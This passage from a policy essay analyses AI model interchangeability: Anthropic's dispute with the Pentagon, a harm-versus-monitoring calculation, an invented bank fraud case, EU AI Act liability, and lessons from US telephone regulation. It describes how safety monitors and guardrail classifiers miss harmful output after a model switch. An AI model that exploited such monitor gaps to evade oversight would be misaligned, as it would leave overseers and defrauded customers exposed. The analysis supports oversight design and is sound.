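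The rulings conflict on whether the government retaliated, but both stand because each covers a different designation. The contractor ban and the civilian agencies' orders are void, while the Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic under the second law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request.

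The split rulings also make the missed deadline harder to explain. The California court suspended one designation in March, which removed part of the legal pressure to drop Claude for most of the 180 days. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other, and the Pentagon continued moving away from Claude.

Neither court required the Pentagon to keep Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the California order explicitly lets the military change providers. Even in the case it won, Anthropic gained protection from punishment but no right to make a customer accept its limits. A provider's limits last only as long as its customers would rather accept them than leave. GSA's March draft would have banned refusals under a vendor's own policies, leaving companies that sell to the government unable to impose even these limits.

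### How much better a monitor would have to be

A simple model helps to weigh a move towards less safe models against better monitoring:

residual harm = sum over all models of [share of use × harm rate × (1 − share caught)]

The harm rate is how often a model would cause harm if nobody checked it, and the share caught is the fraction of that harm that monitors stop. Suppose everyone uses provider A's model, its harm rate is 1 in arbitrary units, and monitors catch half the harm. Residual harm is the share of use times the harm rate times the share missed, or 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Then a law makes switching easy, and 30% of use moves to other providers.

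| What happens to the 30% that moves | Residual harm |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because everyone stays with A | 0.50 |
| The new model is three times as harmful, and monitors still catch 50% | 0.80 |
| The new model is three times as harmful, and monitors catch only 30% of its harm | 0.98 |
| The new model is three times as harmful, and nobody monitors it | 1.25 |
| The new model is a third as harmful, and monitors still catch 50% | 0.40 |

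With the more harmful model, the average harm rate rises to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6. To bring residual harm back to 0.5, monitors would have to catch about 69% of harm (1 − 0.5 ÷ 1.6) instead of 50%. If they can improve only on the new model, they would have to catch about 83% of its harm. That would be hard to achieve just after a switch, because monitors often do worse on a model they weren't tuned for.

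The last row of the table shows the hopeful case, in which people use easy switching to leave a dangerous provider. When 30% of use goes to a model three times as harmful, harm rises by 0.30, but when the same share goes to a model a third as harmful, it falls by only 0.10. Three people would therefore have to move towards safety to offset each one who moved away from it. That ratio depends on the numbers chosen and on everyone starting with the middle model, but the harm added by moves to the worse model will outweigh the harm avoided by equal moves to the safer one whenever harm rates differ by multiples like these.

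The portable-monitor prediction can be tested in the same way. Suppose a monitor catches 70% of harm wherever a deployer installs one, and that a common format raises the share of use with a monitor from 60% to 90%. Monitors then catch 63% of all harm instead of 42%, so if nobody changes models, residual harm falls from 0.58 to 0.37. If 30% of use also moves to the model that is three times as harmful, residual harm is 0.59, almost the same as before the law. If the monitor also catches only 50% of harm on the new model, residual harm rises to about 0.75.

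The formula treats the people who move as typical, but they may not be. Someone whose requests keep being refused has more reason to leave than someone who only wants to block a lost card. If 30% of ordinary use moves but 90% of harmful requests do, the average harm rate for those requests rises to 2.8, and monitors would have to catch about 82%. It is unclear how much of that increase a mandate would cause, because people set on misuse can already download an open-weight model. A mandate would mostly change what ordinary deployers do, and for them the worst row in the table is a realistic danger. A company that changes models to avoid refusals may well find its monitor's alarms just as tiresome and remove the monitor too.

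## Who is responsible when a system built from replaceable parts causes harm?

Suppose the bank moves to provider B's model on 9 November after a short trial, but doesn't retest its monitor. A week later, a fraudster phones a customer, claims to work for the bank and tells her to move her savings to a "safe account". She asks the bank's assistant whether this is normal. It answers that the bank sometimes asks customers to do this and that she should act quickly. The monitoring firm's guardrail classifier scores the answer 0.41, below its threshold of 0.5, and lets it through. The customer loses €8,000.

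| Company | What it knew | What it logged | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank | That this kind of fraud is common, and that it had just changed models | The conversation and the model's general name | Tried old questions about fraud on B's model before the move |
| Gateway operator | Where it sent each request | Times, routes and the model name requested | Reported any change of version or route |
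| Provider B | Its model's test results and the version running | The request and answer, for a limited time | Trained the model to warn about this fraud, or disclosed the weakness |
| Monitoring firm | Its error rates on A's answers | The score and the threshold | Asked for a retest, or lowered the threshold until it had one |

Any of the four could have prevented the loss, so each can argue that another should have. The bank looks the most careless, but it can reply that it paid the monitoring firm to catch bad answers. The firm may not have known about the move. The common format removed an accidental warning, because if B's answers had arrived in an incompatible format, the firm's software would have stopped working and somebody would have phoned the bank.

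### What a missing version number hides

The bank's log contains only the model's general name, so an investigator is left with at least three possible explanations. The bank may have tested the model carelessly, B may have released a new version after the bank's trial, or the gateway may have sent the request to a backup model because B's was busy. A different company would be mostly to blame in each case.

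Asking the question again doesn't establish why the customer got the harmful answer. If the investigator sends it to B's current model 100 times and never gets that answer, the model probably gives it less than 3% of the time (at a rate of 3%, the chance of seeing none in 100 tries is about 5%). The customer was unlucky if the same version answered her, but if a different version did, the test provides almost no evidence about what happened.

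The investigator also couldn't tell which other customers had used the faulty version, or whether B already knew about its weakness. Even a record of the version is of limited use if B has retired the model and kept no copy that an investigator can run.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. As the model's provider, B must document the model for companies that build on it. If B has signed the code of practice, it keeps this documentation for at least ten years, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The bank is probably both the assistant's provider and its deployer.

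An assistant that answers questions and blocks cards is probably not "high-risk" under the Act, so the bank avoids most of the heavier duties. The bank must still make clear to customers that they are dealing with AI, though that would have done little to protect this customer. The law firm COBALT (2026) notes that the Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026 despite delays to other parts, and AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, confirms that the delay does not cover systems that interact directly with people.

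The bank would have much more to do if it let the assistant assess loan applications, because the Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, lists the duties. The system's provider must document it, manage its quality, check that it meets the Act's requirements before anyone uses it, and correct or withdraw it if it doesn't comply. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend its use if it may present a serious enough risk. A bank that follows financial services law on internal governance automatically meets the monitoring duty and much of the quality management duty.

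Article 25 determines when another company takes over the system provider's duties. Suppose the bank bought its loan assistant from a software company that built it on A's model. The bank becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the assistant or makes a "substantial modification" to it. A company also becomes the provider if it gives an ordinary AI system a new, high-risk purpose.

It is unclear whether replacing A's model with B's is a substantial modification. Under the Act, a change is substantial only if the original provider did not plan for it in its conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance or purpose. A new model could easily affect accuracy, which is one of the requirements. But the software company could have planned for replacements, perhaps by declaring in advance that it would accept any model that passed a fixed set of tests. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems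 under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on the subject. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that draft guidelines on classification also address systems in which several components jointly influence a decision.

If the bank becomes the provider, the software company stops being the provider of that system but still has to help. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the company to give the bank help that includes technical documentation, a list of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. However, the company is exempt from all of this if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of service might be enough.

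Companies that supply models, tools or services for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access they will give it. This requirement probably covers B, the gateway operator and the monitoring firm. The Omnibus added fines for suppliers that break these rules.

### What the delays change

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A system already on the market by then stays exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

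This exemption could discourage switching models. If replacing the model counts as a significant change, moving to B would bring the bank's old loan assistant under the full set of duties, which gives the bank a reason to keep an ageing model. If it doesn't count, the bank could replace the model every year and never have to comply with those duties. The Omnibus's preamble says the exemption lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged", which suggests that a new model would often end it.

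The Omnibus also gives the AI Office sole authority over many systems whose provider also made the underlying model. If a shop builds an assistant on another company's model, a national authority generally supervises the assistant while the AI Office supervises the model. Investigating one bad answer might then require both authorities. This matters less for banks, because national authorities supervise many of their systems whoever made the model.

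### Who pays the customer

Even if a regulator fined all four companies, the customer would not get her €8,000 back. She would need a claim under contract or liability law to recover it, and her only contract is with the bank. The bank could then try to recover the money from its suppliers, but their contracts may prevent it. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes how AI providers use standard contracts to disclaim liability while reserving the right to change or withdraw their services. A very large customer can get better terms, as the US government did with its GSA clause.

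Apart from any contract claim, an American customer could sue for negligence, which generally requires showing that a company failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's argument that people cannot foresee many AI errors unless the system is explainable. The bank could certainly foresee this type of fraud. It would have a better defence if B's model had answered such questions well in the trial and then changed.

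American product law can make sellers pay for harm from defective goods without proof of carelessness, but it is unsettled how far this applies to software, let alone to advice that a model writes. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses like this one.

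In Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, a review of the paper by Cobbe and colleagues notes that the involvement of many people has already led to arguments for strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. If the bank had to compensate the customer automatically, she wouldn't need to work out which of four companies had failed. The bank would also have a strong reason to keep good records, since it would need them to recover the money.

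### Why a chain of suppliers weakens responsibility

A company usually knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps theirs, but often no one further along the chain. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon". The bank may not know which cloud company runs B's model, and B may not know that a bank is using it to answer questions about fraud. A proper risk assessment requires knowing both who runs the model and how it is used, and often no single company knows both.

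Easier replacement can make this worse, because the companies involved may differ from one request to the next. If the gateway sends each message to whichever model is cheapest at that moment, two customers who ask the same question may get answers from different providers.

But the same paper contains an argument for interchangeability. It attributes much of the providers' power to customers depending on a provider more than the provider depends on any one customer. Easier switching would reduce that imbalance and make it easier for customers to refuse disclaimers.

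Cobbe and colleagues also criticised the draft AI Act for placing duties on companies too far from development to meet them, which might tempt those companies to pretend they could. The documentation and testing access in the Omnibus partly address this objection, at least where the original provider hasn't opted out.

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a regulated company such as a bank may be unaware of a risk. The supplier may keep the risk confidential, the supplier may not know about it either, or the risk may arise only when different companies' products interact. The bank's case fits the third reason well, because the harm came from combining B's fluent, polite answer with a classifier tuned to A's style.

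They propose that the bank should remain primarily responsible, but that regulators should also hold suppliers responsible according to their contribution, knowledge and ability to prevent harm. Microsoft, which funded the research, might welcome its customers staying primarily responsible, but probably would not welcome suppliers sharing responsibility.

These arguments rest on how supply chains and laws work, and neither paper counts the victims who have failed to get compensation. Even basic facts about who supplies whom are hard to find. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations. It presents such mapping as a necessary step towards better accountability, but public documents leave out private deals, such as a bank's contract with its monitoring firm.

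### When one company's duty lets another do less

Making the bank responsible for everything would be simpler, but B might then take less care. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duty on their suppliers, who might then relax their own checks. The article summarises research that its author, Benjamin Laufer, and two colleagues published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), an earlier version of that research, gives the mathematics.

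In their simplest model, a developer brings a product to some level of safety and a specialist, such as the bank, then raises it further. They share the revenue, which grows with the product's final safety. Each company's costs rise with the square of its own contribution, so contributing twice as much costs four times as much. If they split the revenue equally, then

each company's profit = 0.5 × final safety − (its own contribution)²

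A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, for the final product, or for both.

| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the final product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the final product | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
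| 0.5 for the developer's model and 1 for the final product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If the final product must meet a minimum safety level of 0.49, the developer can stop investing in safety because the specialist will meet the minimum alone rather than abandon the product. The specialist nearly doubles its effort, but the product ends up slightly less safe than it was without any rule. A minimum can reduce safety in this way only when it is below the level the companies would have reached without it. A strict rule for the final product raises safety, but in this example it leaves the specialist with no profit. When both companies have to contribute, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without regulation.

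The article's model treats safety as a single quantity that either company can supply. In practice, the bank may be unable to make up for poor training by buying a better filter. The article also says the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. Still, it suggests a risk for outside monitoring. If a law made banks hire monitors but required nothing of model providers, those providers might spend less on their own safeguards.

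Easier switching might reduce that risk. Laufer and colleagues find that a narrower range of rules backfires when the specialist receives more of the revenue, and a bank that can leave B can probably negotiate a better deal. But their model has only one developer, so it doesn't cover what happens when the specialist can switch.

Delays in the AI Act have created almost the opposite situation, because duties for model providers already apply while those for high-risk systems do not. In one of the paper's numerical examples, regulating only the developer slightly improved safety for all three specialists. But that example assumes a minimum level of safety, whereas many of the model providers' duties concern documentation.

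### Could separate parts make responsibility clearer?

If one company supplies the model, the filter and the application, the customer knows whom to blame. Finding out what went wrong may be harder, because messages between the parts never leave that company and it controls all the records. In the bank's system, messages pass between companies that can each keep a copy. If one of them altered its log, the others' copies would expose the change. Telephone companies use a similar chain of records to trace calls back to their source.

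If every message had a shared reference number and all four companies kept their records, the investigator might find that the bank had tested B's 3 November version, but that a version released on 12 November answered the customer. The investigator might also find that the gateway passed the answer on unchanged and that the monitor scored it before the customer saw it. These facts would rule out a backup model as the source of the answer and show that B had changed its model after the bank's test.

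Logs can make the cause of a failure clearer in a modular system than in an integrated one, but they would not show whether the model's developer should have trained it better or whether the monitoring firm was negligent in setting its threshold. Each component might have worked as its maker promised, with the harm arising from the combination. Someone still has to decide who should have prevented it.

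The investigator also needs records of people's decisions. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) builds on a proposal by Cobbe and others for "reviewability", which means recording relevant information throughout the process, not just inside the software. Here, those records would include who approved the move to B, which test results they saw and why they didn't retest the monitor.

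Existing law requires only part of this. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to log events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications. For remote biometric identification, the Act lists details to record, such as when each use started and ended. It has no such list for a loan assistant and doesn't explicitly require logging the model's version.

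Companies must keep the logs they control for at least six months, but a system's provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years. A customer who discovers a bad loan decision after a year might find a full description of how the system should have worked, but no record of what it did. Banks keep their logs under financial services law, which may require a longer period. To limit the privacy risk, the gateway could keep only a digital fingerprint of each message, which is enough to check whether the bank's copy is genuine.

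A version number is only B's claim about which model it ran. Digitally signing each answer together with the version number would make the claim hard for B to deny later, but wouldn't prove it true. The bank could send the same test questions every day and look for sudden changes in the answers. Checking is easier if the bank runs an open-weight model itself, because the bank can then fingerprint the model's files. The log should also identify the guardrail classifier's version, its threshold and the bank's instructions, since a change in any of these could explain the miss.

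The bank also needs notice before B changes a model. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires providers to cover planned changes and software updates in the instructions and to tell deployers if the system doesn't comply. Neither duty guarantees the bank time to test a new model before it goes live.

Finally, the contracts or the law should name the company responsible for revalidation. When the bank chooses to switch, it is the obvious candidate, because it knows about the switch first and can delay it. It can pay the monitoring firm to do the testing. If B changes its model without warning, B should be responsible for the resulting harm until it has told its customers. B should also have to provide test access and meet a minimum standard, so that it doesn't do less because the bank has a duty to revalidate.

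A law that required a common format could also require every answer to include the exact model version and a shared reference number. Providers would have much less reason to object to this than to disclosing the model's reasoning, because these details reveal little that a competitor could copy.

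## What did telephone interconnection do for call filtering and for fraud?

Telephone companies have had to open their networks for more than half a century, so their history offers a longer test of the two predictions than anything in AI. American customers won the right to attach their own equipment to a phone line, which did little damage. Carriers also had to pass on one another's calls. That made phone service cheaper and more competitive, but it also helped fraudsters hide, and the US was still trying to fix the problem in 2026.

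### AT&T's veto and the test that replaced it

Until 1968, AT&T, which ran most of the American phone system, barred customers from attaching any device it had not supplied. It argued that outsiders' equipment could injure repair workers, drown out other people's calls or disrupt the signals that controlled the network. A model provider could make a similar argument against letting outsiders attach a monitor.

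Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold the Carterfone, a cradle that linked a telephone handset to a two-way radio so that someone on an oil field could join a phone call. The cradle had no electrical connection to the phone line, but phone companies banned it, and customers who used it risked losing their service. In its *Carterfone* decision of 1968, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, found that the device did no harm and struck down the ban. Phone companies could still exclude harmful equipment.

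AT&T then began requiring customers to rent a protective box from the phone company and place it between the line and any outside device. AT&T's own phones did not need the box, so this safety measure also made competitors' products more expensive.

In 1975, the FCC replaced the box with a registration system, called Part 68 after its place in the federal rules. A manufacturer had to show that its device met published limits and register it with the FCC. Phone companies then had to let customers plug it in. For example, a device could not send machine-made signals stronger than about an eighth of a milliwatt, averaged over three seconds. A phone company could still disconnect a device that caused harm, but it could not refuse one because a competitor had made it.

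This kind of rule works well for electrical harm, which is easy to measure. Two laboratories with the same meter should agree, and a phone that passes today will probably behave the same way next month. Neither is true of a language model. Part 68 protected only the network and the people who worked on it, so an automatic dialler could pass every test and still be used to call pensioners about fake tax bills. Certification of AI assistants has the same limit, because similar tests could show that a product handles a common format correctly but not that its answers are safe.

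The right to attach equipment produced some safety devices. *Dialing Back* (Mahoney, 2015), a report for the American group Consumers Union, describes call blockers that cost about $50 to $110 and plugged into a home phone line. No phone company could veto them. But the owner typically had to enter the numbers to block or allow, and one household's list is a weak defence against callers who keep changing their number.

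### A filter that rang along with the phone

Nomorobo, a free service that a small outside company launched in 2013, did better by collecting information from many households. It filtered robocalls, which are automatically dialed calls that usually play a recorded message. It is probably the closest precedent for an independent safety layer on a network that somebody else runs.

Nomorobo relied on "simultaneous ring", a feature that lets one incoming call ring on two phones. Phone companies offered it so that people could answer their home number on a mobile. Nomorobo used it like this:

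1. The customer switches on simultaneous ring and enters a Nomorobo number as the second phone.
2. When somebody calls, the phone company rings the customer and Nomorobo's server together.
3. The server reads the caller's number. It checks the number against a blacklist and looks at how often that number has been calling Nomorobo's other customers.
4. If the call looks like a robocall, the server picks up before the customer does and ends it, so the customer's phone rings only once.
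5. If the call looks normal, the server leaves it alone and the phone keeps ringing.

Nomorobo built its blacklist from complaints to the government, customer reports, and calls to a set of abandoned phone numbers that honest callers had little reason to dial. It prompted suspicious callers to type in a number to prove they were human, and it kept a list of permitted robocalls, such as school closure notices. By late 2015, about 280,000 people had subscribed. Of 40 volunteers who tried it for the magazine Consumer Reports, 34 gave it at least four stars out of five.

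Nomorobo didn't need a phone company's cooperation, as long as the company offered simultaneous ring. Most internet phone services did, but traditional landlines, which about half of home phone users still had, generally did not, and neither did mobile networks. So Nomorobo's reach depended on a feature engineers had designed for another purpose, much as an AI monitor's reach depends on which fields a provider happens to return. Henning Schulzrinne, a former chief technology officer of the FCC, told Mahoney that smartphone blocking apps had a similar problem, because phone platforms made it hard for third parties to intervene in a call.

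The large carriers could have filled the gap themselves. Primus, a Canadian phone company, had been filtering calls on landlines and internet lines at no extra charge since 2007. When a call came from a number that other customers had reported, Primus asked the caller to record a name and let the customer decide whether to answer. A few American companies showed interest after Primus presented the system in 2012, but none adopted it. Mahoney found that AT&T charged landline customers $8.50 a month to block ten numbers of their choice.

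The carriers had some good reasons to hesitate. A blacklist can block an innocent person whose number a fraudster has spoofed, and that person may never learn why their calls fail or which of several filter operators to complain to. Verizon worried about blocking emergency notices. Phone companies also have a legal duty to connect calls, which kept the network open to every caller. For decades the FCC had treated blocking as a breach of that duty, which discouraged carriers from filtering.

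On 18 June 2015, the FCC voted to clarify that carriers could offer call-blocking tools to customers who wanted them. This removed the carriers' legal excuse for not offering the tools but didn't require them to do so. The next month, 45 state attorneys general urged five large carriers to offer better tools, and AT&T and CenturyLink pointed customers to existing ones.

In January 2016, Time Warner Cable began letting its internet phone customers turn Nomorobo, an outside call filter, on or off in their account settings (Consumer Reports, 2016). Nomorobo already worked with most big companies' internet phone services, but many customers had never heard of it, and those who wanted it had to set it up themselves. An outside filter can thus be available to everyone with the right kind of line but protect few of them until the phone company adds it to the account settings.

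Primus had found that filtering also helped it keep customers, 87% of whom reportedly gave the filter as their main reason for staying. This is evidence for the portable-monitor prediction that customers who can leave will reward a supplier for safety. But customers notice robocalls for themselves, unlike an AI assistant's rare failures.

### How callers became hard to identify

Nomorobo's filter could spot a number that called 5,000 people in an hour, but it was weak against spoofing, which means faking the number a call displays. If a machine showed a different fake number on each of its 5,000 calls, each number would appear only once.

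Spoofing is possible because the phone network was built for a few companies that trusted one another, so the receiving carrier displayed whatever number it was sent. Competition then brought in thousands of new carriers, and the Telecommunications Act of 1996 required all of them to connect with each other, directly or indirectly. Internet calling let almost anyone call from anywhere and choose the number displayed. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, told Mahoney that such calls commonly crossed four, five or six networks.

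Calls also became cheaper. The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) says that an international call cost a dollar or more per minute fifty years ago, while wholesale calls to American mobiles now cost less than a cent per minute. Carriers competing for business also began to bill in six-second steps instead of rounding up to a full minute. At one cent per minute, a million six-second calls would cost $10,000 with rounding and $1,000 without it. That saving greatly helps a fraudster who needs only a few victims per million calls.

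Interconnection was only one of the causes. Internet calling would have become cheap without it, and the network could have checked callers' numbers from the start. But the duty to connect let a call accepted by one careless carrier reach every phone in the country.

Suppose the fraudster who told the bank's customer to move her savings had called an American phone and displayed the bank's number. The call might have passed from a small internet phone company through two wholesale carriers to her carrier. Her carrier could say it had only delivered the call, and each wholesaler could say it had only passed it on. The internet phone company could blame its own customer, who might have closed the account by then. This is the fifth step of the weak-model prediction, in which each company blames another.

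### Signing calls and tracing them

Congress responded in 2019 with the TRACED Act, which led the FCC to require caller-ID authentication from June 2021. The system has the name STIR/SHAKEN, after two sets of technical standards. The carrier that puts a call onto the internet phone network adds a digitally signed statement containing its own name, the caller's number and a grade. The statement travels with the call, and the receiving carrier uses a public key to check that nobody has altered it. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) explains the grades:

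- **A** means that the carrier knows its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number.
- **B** means that it knows the customer but has not verified the link to the number.
- **C** means that it cannot vouch for either, as when a call arrives from abroad.

A carrier needs a certificate to sign calls, which it can get only after obtaining a token from the system's administrator. More than 1,900 providers took part in 2025, according to the *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026) from STI-GA, the industry body that governs the system.

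The signature is often lost along a call's route because it works only on internet-based networks and older switches strip it out. INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), two trade groups, told the FCC that gaps in internet-based connections along the route undermine the system. TNS (2026), a company that sells call analytics, reports that the seven largest American carriers sign about 85% of the traffic they exchange with other carriers, while smaller carriers sign about 20%.

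A signature can also be wrong. TNS found that 17% of confirmed spoofed calls had an A grade, which no spoofed call should have. In 2024, the carrier Lingo Telecom gave A grades to 3,978 spoofed calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice.

The FCC also cites a figure from Numeracle, which sells caller-identity services, that 48% of illegal calls carry an A. This need not conflict with the 17%, because many illegal calls are not spoofed. A fraudster can rent a real number, and a carrier that has verified this can truthfully give the call an A. The grade covers the caller's right to use the number, not what the caller intends to say. Similarly, a signed model version would not show that an answer was safe.

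Traceback follows an illegal call back through each carrier that passed it on, and it works even when the signature is missing. The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium of phone companies, runs it under the FCC's oversight. The group first asks the carrier whose customer received the call which company handed it the call. The carrier looks this up and enters the name in a shared online portal. The group then asks the named company the same question, and repeats this until it reaches the company where the call began or one that doesn't answer.

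Investigators once needed a separate subpoena for each company in the chain. Since January 2024, carriers have had to reply to tracing requests within 24 hours. In the fraudster's case, three replies would lead from the customer's carrier to the small internet phone company, which could then identify its own customer. Filters such as Nomorobo can also help, because the group accepts suspicious calls from them as starting points for traces. An outside monitor can therefore help people who have never used it, if someone has a duty to follow up its alarms.

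The results are mixed. In 2024, the group began 3,606 tracebacks of suspected illegal robocalls and identified 714 providers, 275 of them for the first time. The originating company warned or cut off the caller in 69% of completed tracebacks, down from 84% the year before. Fines do little to compensate, since the US government collected none in 2024 for breaches of the main law on robocalls and spoofing.

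### A list of who may connect

In 2021, the FCC opened the Robocall Mitigation Database, where every provider must file a description of how it prevents illegal calls. Other carriers may not accept calls directly from a company that isn't listed, so the FCC can cut a company off from the American network by removing it from the database, without a court case or a fine.

| Date | What the FCC did |
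|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ordered 2,411 providers to correct their filings or explain why they should stay |
| 6 August 2025 | Removed 185 of them |
| 25 August 2025 | Removed over 1,200 more |
| 2 September 2026 | Removed 14 other companies and gave carriers two days to block their calls |

The FCC removed well over half of the providers it had warned, but this took eight months. The FCC (2025) says that all of the first 185 had appeared in at least one traceback as the source of a call, as its entry point into the country or as a company that did not respond. It says it removed the larger group because of inaccurate filings. The FCC (2026) says the 14 companies failed to respond or to take meaningful steps to fix their filings. Some of the removed companies may have carried few illegal calls or none, so the number of removals is a poor measure of how much fraud the FCC stopped.

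The database's usefulness depends on the accuracy of its filings. The FCC's July 2026 proposal, *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), counts over 11,000 filings. In 6,689 of them, the company claims to have at least partly adopted caller-ID authentication, but only 2,143 companies are on the official list of those authorised to sign calls. The FCC asked whether the gap exists because some companies share tokens. A rule that took effect in February 2026, the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), sets a base fine of $10,000 for false information, requires providers to recertify every year, and creates a channel for outsiders to report bad filings.

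The FCC's May 2026 proposal deals with carriers' incentives. Carriers earn money from traffic, so a carrier that asks few questions gets more business. ZipDX, a conferencing company that campaigns against robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls ZipDX had analysed. Carriers kept accepting calls from SK Teleco even after learning from repeated tracebacks about its role in scams.

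Carriers must already take reasonable steps to know their "upstream provider", the company that hands them calls. Under the FCC's proposal, a carrier would also have to find out who owns that company, check its record and speak to one of its leaders. The carrier would have to monitor the company's traffic and refuse it service if it was likely to carry illegal calls. The current rule applies only to a "high volume" of illegal traffic, and the FCC would remove that limit.

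The FCC also wants stricter control over who can sign calls. The governing body told FCC staff that the only tokens it had permanently revoked on its own initiative belonged to companies that hadn't paid their fees or supplied revenue data. It had investigated some complaints about false grades, but the companies involved had fixed the problem and kept or regained their tokens.

In July, the FCC proposed to write into its rules that each related company must file separately. Some excluded operators return under a new name, and the Traceback Group has found sets of companies that appear to be the same business.

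### Did illegal calls fall?

Nobody counts illegal calls directly, so the most useful public series is probably the FCC's record of complaints, which it gave Congress in December 2025. One complaint can appear in more than one column.

| Year | Spoofed caller ID | Sales calls to numbers on the Do Not Call list | Automated or recorded calls, and junk faxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 53,763 | 92,043 | 38,657 |
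| 2021 | 57,075 | 97,677 | 46,189 |
| 2022 | 39,744 | 70,753 | 39,436 |
| 2023 | 31,594 | 57,917 | 31,042 |
| 2024 | 29,180 | 73,028 | 33,137 |

Complaints about spoofing fell by 49% between 2021, when large carriers had to start signing calls, and 2024. Complaints about sales calls fell almost as fast until 2023, by 41% against 45% for spoofing, so something other than authentication may have reduced both, such as better blocking or people giving up on complaining. The two series diverged only in 2024, when complaints about sales calls rose by 26% and those about spoofing fell by another 8%. This is only one year of data, but it is what we would expect if authentication made spoofing harder and some callers switched to real numbers.

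When the FCC (2025) tightened access to phone numbers in December 2025, it said that bad actors had used the growing number of internet phone companies with access to numbering services to get around authentication and traceback.

Total robocalls have not fallen. *Robocalls Aren't Going Away* (Linask, 2025) reports 18.9 billion in the first four months of 2025, nearly 12% more than a year earlier. That total includes legal calls such as appointment reminders, so illegal calls could have fallen while it grew. The repairs seem to have reduced spoofing somewhat but not yet solved the wider problem.

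### How far the comparison with AI holds

Phone calls are standardized in a way that model answers are not. A caller's number means the same thing on every network, so a Nomorobo customer could move to another internet phone company without anyone retesting the filter. The bank's guardrail classifier judges the text itself, so it needs retesting when the bank changes models. The telephone's history is therefore a better guide to monitors that check simple facts than to monitors that judge text. For example, a rule that stops any assistant from exporting more than 50 customer records should work with both provider A's model and provider B's, as long as both express the tool call in the same way.

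Nomorobo blocked calls aimed at its own customers, so its success is not evidence that filters can stop people who want a model's help with a crime.

Regulators license many carriers, while anyone with enough computing power can offer an open-weight model. This difference matters less than it seems, because the FCC applies its robocall rules whether or not a company holds a licence. Many of the companies it worries about are small internet businesses with rented servers and virtual offices. The FCC's power comes mainly from other carriers' duty to refuse calls from anyone not on the list, since a fraudster has to go through the victim's carrier to reach the victim.

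Regulators could partly copy this for AI. They could require a gateway to check who runs each model it offers and to drop any host that failed to keep records or answer investigators. That would protect a bank that buys models through the gateway. It would not affect a person who runs a downloaded model at home, because no other company handles the traffic and could refuse it.

Traceback probably transfers best, because it only requires each company to record what it received and from whom, and to reply quickly when asked. The companies do not have to agree on what a safe answer is. The SK Teleco case suggests that such records achieve little if the companies that receive the traceback results can carry on as before.

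The US made the phone system's problems worse by requiring carriers to connect in 1996 but not requiring them to sign calls until 2021, by which time much of the equipment could not carry a signature. Lawmakers who want interchangeable models could avoid this by making identity and record-keeping part of the interface from the start. They should also state that deployers and gateways may filter, so that they don't have to wait for a ruling allowing it, as carriers did until 2015.

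A carrier with the right to refuse traffic can use it against competitors. The FCC's May proposal would therefore let a carrier cut off another company only on "objectively reasonable" grounds, with written reasons and five business days' notice. AT&T never had to meet such a standard when it banned the Carterfone. A large gateway that also sells its own model would have a similar incentive to declare its rivals' models unsafe.

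## What did number portability change, and what did it hide?

Interconnection let new phone companies compete, but a customer who moved to one still had to give up her number. She had to tell everyone who might call her and reprint her business cards, and she would still miss some calls. Number portability rules remove most of this burden by requiring carriers to let departing customers keep their numbers. Singapore introduced number portability for mobile phones in 1997, the UK and Hong Kong in 1999, and the US in 2003.

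Most of the evidence suggests that portability lowered prices, though some versions had no measurable effect. Portability also made it harder for callers to know which network they were calling and gave thieves a new way to take over somebody else's number.

### How a number moves

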